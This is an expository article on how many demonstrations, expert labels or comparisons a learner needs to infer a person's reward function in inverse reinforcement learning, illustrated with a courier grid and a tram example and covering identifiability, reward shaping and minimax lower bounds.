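# How Many Demonstrations or Comparisons an Agent Needs to Identify a Person's Goals

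## Goals, demonstrations and what a lower bound says

An agent that works for a person, such as a household robot or a journey-planning program, often has to act on goals that nobody has written down. It can watch the person at work, ask which of two outcomes the person prefers, or ask what the person would do in a chosen situation. Each observation takes somebody's time, so it matters in practice how many a learner needs. This question can also be studied mathematically, with answers that hold for every possible learning method.

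Much of the work belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical goal and the machine finds behaviour that scores well on it. IRL does the reverse. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is at Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips, more data than most other applications have, to infer travellers' route preferences and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

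### One small task

Suppose a courier works in a district of 100 street corners. From each corner the courier can go north, east, south or west, and a round lasts 20 moves. The day's first order decides where the round begins, and traffic sometimes diverts a move, so where the courier ends up depends partly on chance.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of such a task. It consists of states (the corners), actions (the four directions), the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the route that led there. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and H is the horizon, which is the number of steps in the task. Here S = 100, A = 4 and H = 20.

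The reward function represents the courier's goal. It assigns a number to each state and action, perhaps +1 for reaching a customer's door and −0.2 for climbing the hill, and the courier tries to earn a high total over the round. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may differ from step to step, so at the same corner the courier may go east on move 3 and turn for home on move 18. A deterministic policy specifies one action for each state and step, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average.

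Three kinds of evidence about the courier come up often. A demonstration is a record of one whole round, including the corners visited and the moves made. An expert label is a single answer to "what would you do here, at this step?" A comparison is an answer to "which of these two rounds is better?" Because people answer inconsistently, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person is more likely to choose the better round when the difference in reward is larger.

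A learner can use this evidence to recover the reward (IRL) or just to behave as well as the courier does (imitation learning). The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to copy the recorded moves without inferring their purpose. Copying is enough while circumstances stay the same. If the city closes a bridge, the copied moves near it are useless, but the reward for reaching customers is unchanged, and a planner can use it to find a new route.

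Rawat and Rust give a real example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little over the years, so past behaviour alone is not enough to predict what buyers would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated the buyers' preferences and used them to compute how the car market would respond to tax rates that Denmark had never tried. However, several rewards can fit the same behaviour, so the reward to be identified must be defined carefully before anyone can count how much evidence is needed to identify it.

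### What counts as enough

Random data cannot guarantee a perfect answer, so a learner's guarantee includes two tolerances. The accuracy ε is the largest error that still counts as success. The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that the learner fails to reach that accuracy, for example because the courier had an unusual week. Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to get its error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

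Both "error" and "observation" need defining because papers use them differently. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, measure error as the value of the expert's policy minus the value of the learner's, and they count whole demonstrations. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between the set of rewards that explain the expert and the set that the learner recovers. They count queries, each of which returns one random next state and one expert label, so a thousand queries provide a very different amount of evidence from a thousand demonstrations.

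An upper bound on sample complexity shows that a particular method succeeds with a given number of observations. A lower bound gives a number of observations below which no method, including those not yet invented, can succeed on every problem in the class. When the two bounds match up to constant and logarithmic factors, the question is settled for that class, because a better method could reduce the number of observations only by such factors. Metelli and colleagues settle their version of IRL by proving a lower bound that uniform sampling nearly attains.

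A bad case for one method is not a lower bound, which must hold for every method. In a well-known example by Ross and Bagnell, a learner that errs with probability ε at each step loses about εH² in total reward. This does not prove that imitation gets much harder as tasks get longer, because behaviour cloning solves the same example without loss after a single demonstration, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. The example applies only to a hypothetical learner with a fixed error rate and leaves open how well a good learner could do with N demonstrations.

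A minimax lower bound, the usual kind, also describes the worst case over a stated class of problems. For every method, the class contains at least one problem on which that method needs at least as many observations as the bound states. No theorem can guarantee this for each problem separately, because a method that ignores the evidence can still be right on some problems. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a textbook on repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, points out that an algorithm that always picks option 1, "as dumb as it is", is perfect whenever option 1 is best. Likewise, a learner that always assumes the courier wants the shortest way home needs no demonstrations when that is the goal.

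So a worst-case bound can hold even if most problems in the class are much easier. Metelli and colleagues say this about their own result and list a problem-by-problem analysis among the open questions. A narrow class can also make the task look too easy, because it gives low bounds that don't apply if the real person falls outside it.

### Two goals, nearly the same data

The proof of a theorem about every possible method relies only on the data, since one cannot check the methods one at a time. If two problems produce nearly the same data but have different correct answers, any method must often be wrong on one of them.

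The general version is Le Cam's two-point method, which *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) states compactly. One picks two candidate truths more than 2ε apart, so that no estimate lies within ε of both. An estimator accurate to within ε could then be used to test which candidate is true, so if no reliable test exists, no such estimator exists either. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains that the relevant measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two candidates give to any one event. A test's error probabilities under the two candidates add up to at least 1 minus this distance.

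Suppose two possible goals for the courier lead to the same moves everywhere except at one corner, which the courier reaches in one round out of 1,000. The chance that the corner has not come up after 100 rounds is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%, and in that case the records don't show which goal the courier has. Any learner will therefore name the wrong goal at least 45% of the time under at least one of the two goals. Reducing this minimum to 1% takes about 3,900 rounds.

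Small preferences, like rare corners, take many demonstrations to identify. Suppose the courier chooses between two streets and is more likely, but not certain, to take the better one, as in the Boltzmann model of a fallible demonstrator. A courier who is indifferent takes the canal street half the time. One who slightly prefers it takes it with probability (1 + b)/2, where b is small. Telling these couriers apart is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one. Slivkins proves that any rule that is right 99% of the time in both cases needs more than 1/(4b²) tosses.

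The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same data. Divergences add up over independent observations. Each choice of street contributes at most 2b², so T choices contribute at most 2Tb². By Pinsker's inequality, twice the squared difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions is at most the divergence, so the difference is at most b√T. A rule that is right 99% of the time must answer "likes the canal" with probability at least 0.99 in one case and at most 0.01 in the other, a difference of at least 0.98. If T is at most 1/(4b²), the difference cannot exceed 0.5, so no such rule exists.

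For b = 0.1, a courier who takes the canal street 55% of the time, the lower bound is 25 observed choices, far fewer than are needed in practice. The obvious rule, which infers a preference when more than 52.5% of trips use the canal street, needs about 2,200 choices to be right 99% of the time whether or not the preference exists. The constants in such bounds are often loose like this, but the lower bound scales correctly. If b is ten times smaller, both numbers are a hundred times larger.

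### Many goals, too few bits

With two candidates the argument captures how hard it is to see a small difference. It misses the difficulty of picking one goal out of a great many, and for this the usual tool is Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it as follows, here with information in bits. Let chance pick one of M goals, each equally likely, and let the learner's guess carry I bits of information about which it was. Then

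probability of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

The term log₂ M is the initial uncertainty about the goal. The other terms bound the uncertainty that remains once the guess is known. Whether the guess is right is a yes-or-no question, so it contributes at most 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, uncertainty about which other goal is the true one adds at most log₂ M bits. When wrong guesses are rare, little uncertainty remains, so the guess must carry nearly all of the log₂ M bits. The data must carry at least as much information about the goal, because the guess is computed from them.

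With M = 2 the right-hand side is never positive, so the inequality gives no useful bound, which is one reason both methods are still used. Metelli and colleagues use both in a single proof. They compare a few similar problems for the case where δ is very small, and apply Fano's inequality to an exponentially large family for the rest. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) had earlier applied Fano's inequality to IRL, with a geometric construction of many problems whose recorded trajectories look almost alike. Finding such a family is the hard part. Scarlett and Cevher call it "somewhat of an art", because the family should be large and its members should produce similar data, yet their correct answers must be far enough apart that an accurate estimate identifies the true member.

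### The courier's policy in bits

Sometimes simple counting is enough. A deterministic policy for the courier assigns one of 4 directions to each of 100 corners at each of 20 steps. Specifying one of four directions takes 2 bits, so the whole policy takes 100 × 20 × 2 = 4,000 bits, and there are 2^4,000 such policies.

One demonstration shows 20 moves, each giving at most 2 bits, for a total of at most 40 bits. The record also lists the corners, but once the starting point and the moves are fixed, the courier's route depends only on traffic, which carries no information about the policy. Identifying the policy takes 4,000 bits, so a learner needs at least 4,000/40 = 100 demonstrations.

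By Fano's inequality, a learner with 50 demonstrations is wrong at least half the time, and it needs at least 90 to be right 90% of the time. Direct counting gives a much stronger bound. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of how to find a few defective items by testing them in batches, proves that with T yes-or-no results the chance of success is at most 2^T divided by the number of possibilities, even if each test is chosen using the results of earlier ones. Applied to the courier, the same reasoning shows that the learner's chance of success after 99 demonstrations is less than one in a trillion.

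The same count gives lower bounds for other kinds of evidence. An expert label gives at most 2 bits, so the learner needs at least 2,000 labels, and 2,000 are enough if it can ask about every corner at every step. A comparison gives at most 1 bit, so the learner needs at least 4,000 comparisons.

Allowing some errors lowers the bound, though not dramatically. Scarlett and Cevher's version of the inequality for approximate answers divides the number of candidates by the number that count as close enough to a given guess. If the learner may get 200 of the 2,000 entries wrong, about 2^1,255 policies are close enough to any guess. The learner then needs 2,745 bits, or 69 demonstrations.

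Knowing something about the courier in advance helps far more. If the policy is the same at every step, specifying it takes only 200 bits, and the bound falls to 5 demonstrations. The figure of 100 is an average over all 2^4,000 policies, nearly all of which send the courier in unrelated directions from one move to the next, as no real courier would. For a learner without such knowledge, though, 100 demonstrations is an optimistic estimate.

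A hundred demonstrations contain exactly 2,000 moves, one for each entry in the policy, but they cover every entry only if no two rounds find the courier at the same corner at the same step, and real rounds overlap. Even if the courier is equally likely to be at any corner at each step, about 37 of the 100 corners are still unrecorded for a given step after 100 independent rounds, and it takes nearly 1,000 rounds to have a 90% chance of recording every entry. The learner has no demonstrated move to copy at a missing entry, and Rajaraman and colleagues use such gaps to build their lower bound for imitation. Rare corners take even longer to record. If the courier reaches a corner at a given step in one round out of 10,000, it takes 10,000 rounds, on average, to record that corner once at that step, although a learner that never sees it may lose very little reward by guessing.

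## What counts as identifying a goal

A learner could watch the courier long enough to know the whole policy and still not know the goal. Whether this matters depends on what the learner has to do next. A firm that wants a robot to repeat the same round needs to know far less about the goal than one that plans to open in another city. Researchers therefore work with several targets, listed here from strongest to weakest.

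| Target | What the learner must find | Can unlimited demonstrations in one known environment reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | The person's own number for every state and action | No |
| Reward up to neutral changes | A reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the person's in every environment | Not without further assumptions |
| Transferable reward | A reward that gives good behaviour in a stated new environment | Sometimes, depending on the new environment |
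| Feasible reward set | All the rewards under which the demonstrated policy is optimal | Yes, if the demonstrations cover every state and step |
| Good policy here | A policy that earns nearly as much as the demonstrator's in this environment | Yes |

The feasible reward set ranks this low because it contains the true reward but doesn't identify which member that is. Anyone who knows the policy and the transition probabilities can compute the set. With finite data, a learner can only approximate it.

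*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for the last column. Unlimited data are sure to settle a question only if any two rewards that produce the same data give the same answer to it. Further processing of the data cannot remove this limit, because anything computed from the courier's policy is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the policy itself.

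### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward is therefore always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

Less trivial rewards can be just as useless. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions a reward that is positive for whatever the expert does in each state and zero for any other action. It explains the behaviour perfectly, but it only restates the policy as a reward. If the city closes a bridge the expert used to cross, a planner with this reward is still rewarded for heading towards it. Sensible explanations can also fit the same behaviour equally well.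 *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) notes that someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. This excludes the zero reward and leads to a linear program that a computer can solve efficiently. But the rule only breaks ties and does not guarantee finding the person's own reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) say that none of a long list of later selection rules guarantees this either.

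Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, in which one assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds

Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Many of the theorems concern tasks without a fixed end, where discounting keeps the totals finite. Along any route, the charge for arriving at a state cancels the bonus for leaving it one step later. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the person's choices do not affect that.

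Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that scaling and shaping are the only changes to a reward function guaranteed not to make a worse policy look best, whatever the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping is still the only addition with this guarantee even when certain kinds of facts about the transitions are known.

The terms cancel, however, only if each one uses the state where the move actually ends. If the reward is a number for each state and action, as it is for the courier, the shaping term has to be an average over possible next states, and that average depends on the current transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the old average no longer cancels. For rewards of this kind, the only changes that are harmless in every environment are multiplying all rewards by the same positive number and adding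 the same constant to every reward.

### What a noisy expert reveals

A perfect expert shows only which action is best. An expert who sometimes takes worse actions shows more, because the frequency of each action indicates how much worse it is. The standard model is the entropy-regularised expert, who maximises total reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. Such an expert takes each action with probability

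π(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)]), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].

Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, E denotes the average over next states, and V(s), the value of state s, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means the expert makes fewer mistakes. This model rules out the zero reward, under which the expert would choose every action equally often. If β is known, the model also fixes the reward's scale.

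Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Unlimited demonstrations reveal π, and the known environment determines the average, but neither determines V. A learner can't rule out any choice of V, because putting arbitrary numbers into the formula produces a reward that gives back the same π, with probabilities that still add up to 1. Two rewards that fit the same expert therefore differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ is the difference between their value functions. This difference is potential shaping, with the average taken in the present environment. The simpler Boltzmann model, which has no entropy bonus, leaves the same ambiguity.

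Cao and colleagues proved this result for entropy-regularised experts. Magnac and Thesmar had proved it in economics in 2002, for a model that Kang (2026) shows to be equivalent in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the rewards for situations that never come up are also undetermined.

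If the courier's task had no fixed end, the reward would consist of 400 numbers, one for each corner and direction. The policy supplies only three independent numbers per corner, or 300 in total, because the four probabilities at each corner must add up to 1. The main gap is therefore 100 undetermined numbers, one for each corner.

### One tram passenger, two goals

A task with two states shows most clearly whether these missing numbers matter. Suppose a city has a north bank and a south bank, and a passenger takes one tram a day, red or blue. The red tram ends on the south bank and the blue tram on the north bank, wherever the passenger boards. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.8, and consider two possible goals.

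| | Enjoys the red tram | Likes the south bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for each red ride, 0 for each blue ride | 1.25 for each day that begins on the south bank, 0 on the north bank |
| Share of red rides now | 73% | 73% |
| Share of red rides after the two trams swap destinations | 73% | 27% |

The first passenger values a red ride 1 more than a blue ride. For the second, a red ride means waking up on the south bank tomorrow, which is worth 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 today. Red has the same advantage for both passengers, so they behave the same way, and their rewards differ by a shaping term with Φ(south) = 1.25 and Φ(north) = 0. An observer therefore can't tell them apart by watching them ride the present network, however many rides it sees.

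When the city swaps the destinations, one passenger keeps taking the red tram most days while the other changes to blue. A ticket-booking agent that has settled on the first reward would leave the second passenger on the north bank. If neither passenger ever made mistakes, both would always take red before the swap, and they would always take opposite trams after it.

### A second environment

A learner can resolve this ambiguity by watching which tram the passenger takes after the swap. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if entropy-regularised experts pursue the same reward in two environments that differ in the right way, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

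*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple, exact meaning for "in the right way." Each environment allows its own family of shaped rewards. If a potential in the first environment and a potential in the second produce the same shaped reward, and that reward differs from the true one by more than a constant, an observer of the two policies cannot rule it out.

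Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a calculation. They stack the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix, with a row for each state and action and two columns for each of the S states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, its number of independent columns, is 2S − 1. The constant always makes one column redundant. For the tram network before and after the swap, the rank is 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

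They also tried a grid the size of the courier's district, with 100 squares and four moves. A step to a random neighbouring square replaced the chosen move 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. The rank condition held, and they recovered the true reward, up to a constant, from the two experts' policies. The condition also held in all 100 of their random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, which suggests that failures come from special structure rather than bad luck.

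A different discount factor can also distinguish the two goals, without any change to the environment. Among more impatient passengers, with γ = 0.4, one who enjoys the red tram still rides it 73% of the time, but one who likes the south bank values getting there at 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 and takes the red tram only 62% of the time. In practice, the learner must observe two people who share a goal but differ in patience, and know how patient each of them is.

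A fixed horizon helps for a similar reason. The choice at the last step depends only on immediate reward, while choices at earlier steps also depend on progressively more future reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies a reward that stays the same throughout the task, provided the learner knows any reward for the final state. Suppose the courier's district is a 10-by-10 grid without traffic, each round begins at one outer corner of the grid, and a move off the edge leaves the courier in place. Every street corner is then within 18 moves of the start, and by their theorem 19 steps are enough. The courier's 20 steps would therefore identify an unchanging goal in a single environment, if the courier is entropy-regularised and the learner knows the policy exactly. If the reward may differ from step to step, the fixed horizon no longer helps, and 2,000 numbers remain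 undetermined, one for each street corner at each step.

The rank test assumes that the policy is known exactly, which is a strong assumption. Two environments can pass the test and still be almost useless for telling goals apart. If the city runs a network on which 1% of trams end on the wrong bank, instead of swapping them all, the rank is still 3. But the passenger who enjoys the red tram takes it 73.1% of the time, and the one who likes the south bank takes it 72.7% of the time. Telling them apart with 99% reliability takes about 270,000 rides, compared with 23 after a complete swap.

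*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with an angle between the two environments' shaping families. The first angle is always zero because both families contain the constants. The second measures how much the families otherwise differ, and the larger it is, the better the recovered reward transfers to a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for selecting informative environments when the learner can choose which ones to watch.

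In some tasks, no number of environments is enough to identify a person's goals. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any task with an exogenous variable, meaning one the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather. A courier who loves rain and one who hates it may make exactly the same deliveries, because neither can affect the rain. This ambiguity does not harm predictions of behaviour, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know how happy the courier is.

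### Assumptions in place of a second environment

Often there is only one environment to observe, and the learner needs knowledge from elsewhere. Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in every state and set it to zero, so a policy of always taking that action earns nothing. Kang explains that in John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, this action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model.

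Writing a₀ for the known action, the earlier formula becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − (1/β) log π(a₀|s),

with the average taken over the states that follow a₀. This is one equation per state, and because γ is below 1 the system has exactly one solution. V was the only unknown, so the whole reward follows.

Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the reward depends on the state alone. Adversarial IRL, a method that trains a reward model to distinguish the expert's actions from a learner's, relies on this assumption to separate reward from potential. According to Kang, the separation also requires deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected environment and training that reaches an exact optimum.

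In the tram example, the inferred reward depends on which assumption the learner makes. If it assumes that blue rides are worth zero on both banks, the only reward that fits is one for enjoying the red tram. If it assumes that only the place matters, the only reward that fits, up to a constant, is one for liking the south bank. Both assumptions are standard, but applied to the same rides they lead to opposite predictions about the swap. Kang calls the economists' assumption a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for behaviour in the present environment, since some reward of this form fits any policy. But when the assumption is used to predict behaviour after the transitions change, it is a substantive claim about the person and can be false.

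Another option is to assume that the reward has a simple structure. Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to change during the task and look for one that fits the expert's policy with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extends each stretch of constant reward as far as the policy allows, and provably finds the minimum in polynomial time. They also look for rewards built from as few underlying features as possible, which amounts to minimising the rank of a matrix, and solve an approximate version of that problem. Both methods are reasonable when people's goals are simple in these ways, but this cannot be confirmed from the demonstrations, because more complicated rewards fit them equally well.

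Knowing the features in advance helps more. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity, an exogenous variable, drifts up and down. With 400 states, identifying the reward up to a constant requires a matrix of rank 799, and two versions of the environment gave a rank of only 552. They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. The matrix, enlarged to include this restriction, had the full rank of 803, so they could recover the weights exactly.

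All these results assume that the learner knows how the person's choices depend on the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews further impossibility theorems for the case where the learner must also infer the person's irrationality from the same behaviour.

### Acting well without knowing the reward

To act well, an agent may not need to know which of the remaining rewards is the true one. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended use. On the current tram network, always booking red is best for both passengers, so an agent there gains nothing from knowing which one it serves.

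Rolland and colleagues show that a reward that fits the experts in two observed environments is guaranteed to give optimal behaviour in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow the candidate rewards further. The investment model meets this condition. Its general reward was not identifiable, but the candidate rewards from two environments with low volatility correctly predicted behaviour in one where volatility was at least 15 times higher. In a grid with changing wind, where the reward is never identifiable, observing experts under four wind patterns was enough to plan optimally under a new one.

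When the candidate rewards favour different decisions, an agent can still limit its worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and acting as if it were true. They treat each demonstration or comparison as a constraint on the reward and keep every reward that satisfies all the constraints. They then choose the decision whose largest loss under any of these rewards is smallest. This remaining loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task.

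By this measure, the agent that must book trams after the swap, with only the two original goals as candidates, does poorly. Under either goal, the best policy earns 5 more in discounted reward than the worst. Every red ride is a mistake under one goal and every blue ride is a mistake under the other, so the agent's losses under the two goals always add up to 5. The robust choice is to toss a coin each day, which loses 2.5 under either goal, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee.

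The worst-case loss is larger over the full feasible set. A passenger who values the south bank at 10 and each red ride at −7 would also take red 73% of the time today, and after the swap would prefer blue by 15. More extreme combinations also fit, so the worst-case loss has no limit unless the learner can bound the rewards in advance, as Lazzati and Metelli do by keeping them between 0 and 1. A robust approach therefore still needs assumptions, though bounding the rewards assumes less than knowing the value of a blue ride. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that if the guaranteed loss is still too large, the agent must collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

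More evidence of the same kind may not help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers and poachers. It requires only a reward estimate good enough to choose the leader's strategy, which is a weaker requirement than identifying the follower's reward. Even so, in some games, a learner that sees responses to only one fixed strategy has at most a one-half chance of getting its loss below a certain positive level, however many responses it sees. If the leader varies its strategy to probe the follower's preferences, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, up to logarithmic factors.

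## Lower bounds for recovering a reward function

An agent that wants to hedge across every reward consistent with the evidence first has to work out which rewards those are. For an expert who makes no mistakes, Metelli and colleagues start from an exact description of the feasible reward set. At step h, every feasible reward has the form

r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − L_h(s,a).

V_h can assign any values to states, as long as it is zero after the last step. L_h(s,a) is the loss from taking action a. It is zero if the expert ever takes that action, and otherwise it can be any nonnegative number. All rewards must lie between −1 and 1.

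V and L can be chosen freely, so the set depends only on which actions the expert takes and where every action leads. The learner can find out which actions the courier takes only from the courier, but it could learn where actions lead without the courier, by studying the streets and the traffic.

The known lower bounds differ in which of these facts the learner starts with, so their sample counts are not comparable. In particular, we cannot infer how much of a person's time the learner needs from a large lower bound on environment samples.

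| Result | What the learner already knows | What the bound counts | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio | The expert's policy and where the expert's action leads | Steps along one trajectory | S log S |
| Metelli and colleagues, main theorem | The expert's policy | Samples of the environment | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² |
| Metelli and colleagues, appendix | The environment | Expert labels | SH log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)) |
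| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | The environment and d features that make up the reward | Demonstrations | d divided by the squared error |

### An action the expert never takes

Komanduru and Honorio study a task with S states, two actions and a reward that depends only on the state. The expert always takes action 1, which leads to every state with equal probability, and the learner knows this. It doesn't know where action 2 leads, so it can't tell which rewards would make avoiding action 2 sensible.

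Action 1 is the better choice in a state if its transition probabilities minus action 2's, each difference multiplied by the value of the corresponding next state, add up to a positive number. This condition puts the reward on one side of a plane through the origin, and the conditions for all the states together confine it to a cone.

The proof uses many such cones that don't overlap, constructed from a spherical code, which is a set of points on a sphere with a guaranteed minimum angle between any two. Joining neighbouring points produces a solid with flat faces, such as the 20-faced icosahedron formed by twelve evenly spread points in three dimensions. The rays from the sphere's centre through each face form a cone. Komanduru and Honorio turn each cone into an IRL problem by choosing action 2's probabilities to match it, and they use the direction of the middle of the face to define the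 reward. A reward built for one problem fails in all the others, so a learner that finds a correct reward has also identified the problem. They also require action 1 to be better by a fixed margin in every state, which rules out ties.

Action 2's probabilities are close to uniform in every problem, so trajectories from different problems look similar. With 100 states and the parameters behind the S log S result, each step gives at most 0.035 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits). By Fano's inequality, a learner needs more than 1.6 nats to pick the right problem out of 100 more than half the time, so it fails at least half the time with a trajectory of 47 steps or fewer. This bound is small partly because this version uses only S problems, although spherical codes allow exponentially many when the margin is smaller.

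Metelli and colleagues cite the result as a lower bound on the number of trajectories, but S log S is the number of steps in a single trajectory. These steps are also not demonstrations. The expert takes only action 1, which leads to the same states in every problem, so a recording of the expert, however long, contains no information about which problem is the true one, and someone has to try action 2 to find out.

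Komanduru and Honorio also ran five IRL methods on a task with 7 states and 7 actions. A margin-dependent version of their bound gives about 370 samples for this task. All five methods failed more than half the time with about that many samples or fewer, and improved only with well over 370. These results are consistent with the theorem, but testing five methods cannot confirm it.

### The distance between two sets of rewards

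Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance to measure how far an estimated feasible set is from the true one. They define the distance between two rewards as their largest difference at any state, action and step. The Hausdorff distance is then the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

Both directions are necessary. A learner that returned only the zero reward would pass the check from the estimated set to the true one, since zero is always feasible. A learner that returned every possible reward would pass the check from the true set to the estimated one.

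For the courier, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 means that every true explanation has an estimated counterpart within 0.1 everywhere, and vice versa. Planning with the counterpart of the courier's own reward then loses at most 2Hε = 4 over a round, on a scale from −20 to 20. The learner can't tell from this guarantee which member of the set is that counterpart, for the reasons given in the previous section.

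### Why the bound grows with H³

The main hard case can be set in the courier's district. Suppose that every direction from a certain corner leads to the harbour or the hill with equal probability, and that the courier then stays at that place until the round ends. The courier always goes north. In an alternative version of the district, going east from one corner at one step reaches the harbour with probability 1/2 + η, but everything else is the same, including the courier's behaviour.

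Now suppose the reward is 1 per step on the hill and −1 per step at the harbour. In the alternative version, going east is worse than going north by 2η for every remaining step, so north can still be the better choice even if going east earns a slightly higher immediate reward. In the original version, the same reward would make east the better choice. The smallest change that makes the reward fit the original version is to lower the reward for east and raise the reward for north, each by η per remaining step. The two feasible sets are therefore at least that far apart.

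With up to H steps remaining, a learner that wants an accuracy of ε must detect a change in probability on the order of ε/H. As with the slightly biased coin, this takes on the order of H²/ε² tries. The change could be at any corner, in any direction and at any step, so the learner must check on the order of SAH combinations. Multiplying the tries by the combinations gives a total on the order of H³SA/ε², and the required confidence adds a factor of log(1/δ).

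A different construction gives the term that grows with S. Going north now leads to any of about S/2 places with equal probability, while each other direction makes half of those places slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of clearly different patterns is exponential in S, so by Fano's inequality the learner needs an amount of information proportional to S about each combination. The total is then of order H³S²A/ε².

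The theorem combines the two cases. For every method there is a problem on which it needs, on average, at least

(H³SA / 1024ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool what it sees at different steps, and H³/1024 becomes H²/512.

### Seven million samples of the traffic

For S = 100, A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 7.0 million samples, or 700,000 if traffic is the same at every step. About 90% of each figure comes from the S/5 term. The appendix proves that term only for tasks of at least 131 steps, and the last line of the proof supports a constant several hundred times smaller than the printed one. These problems make the figures for a 20-step task less reliable, but they don't affect the order of growth.

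The harbour-and-hill case gives nearly the same total without that term. The unusual direction can occur at any of 96 corners, in any of the 3 directions other than north, and at any of 10 steps, which makes 2,880 combinations. For ε = 0.1 the change in probability is η = 0.025, so the learner must distinguish a probability of 50% from one of 52.5%. Each try contributes 0.00125 to the KL divergence. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, used here as Pinsker's inequality was for the biased coin, requires a total divergence of at least ln(1/(4δ)) = 3.22. The learner therefore needs about 2,570 tries at each combination, or 7.4 million in all.

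This calculation assumes the learner knows the courier's policy perfectly, and none of the seven million samples involves asking the courier anything. Each query also returns an expert label, but the proof of the main theorem doesn't use the labels. A good traffic simulator could supply all the samples, and a learner that already knew the transition probabilities would need none.

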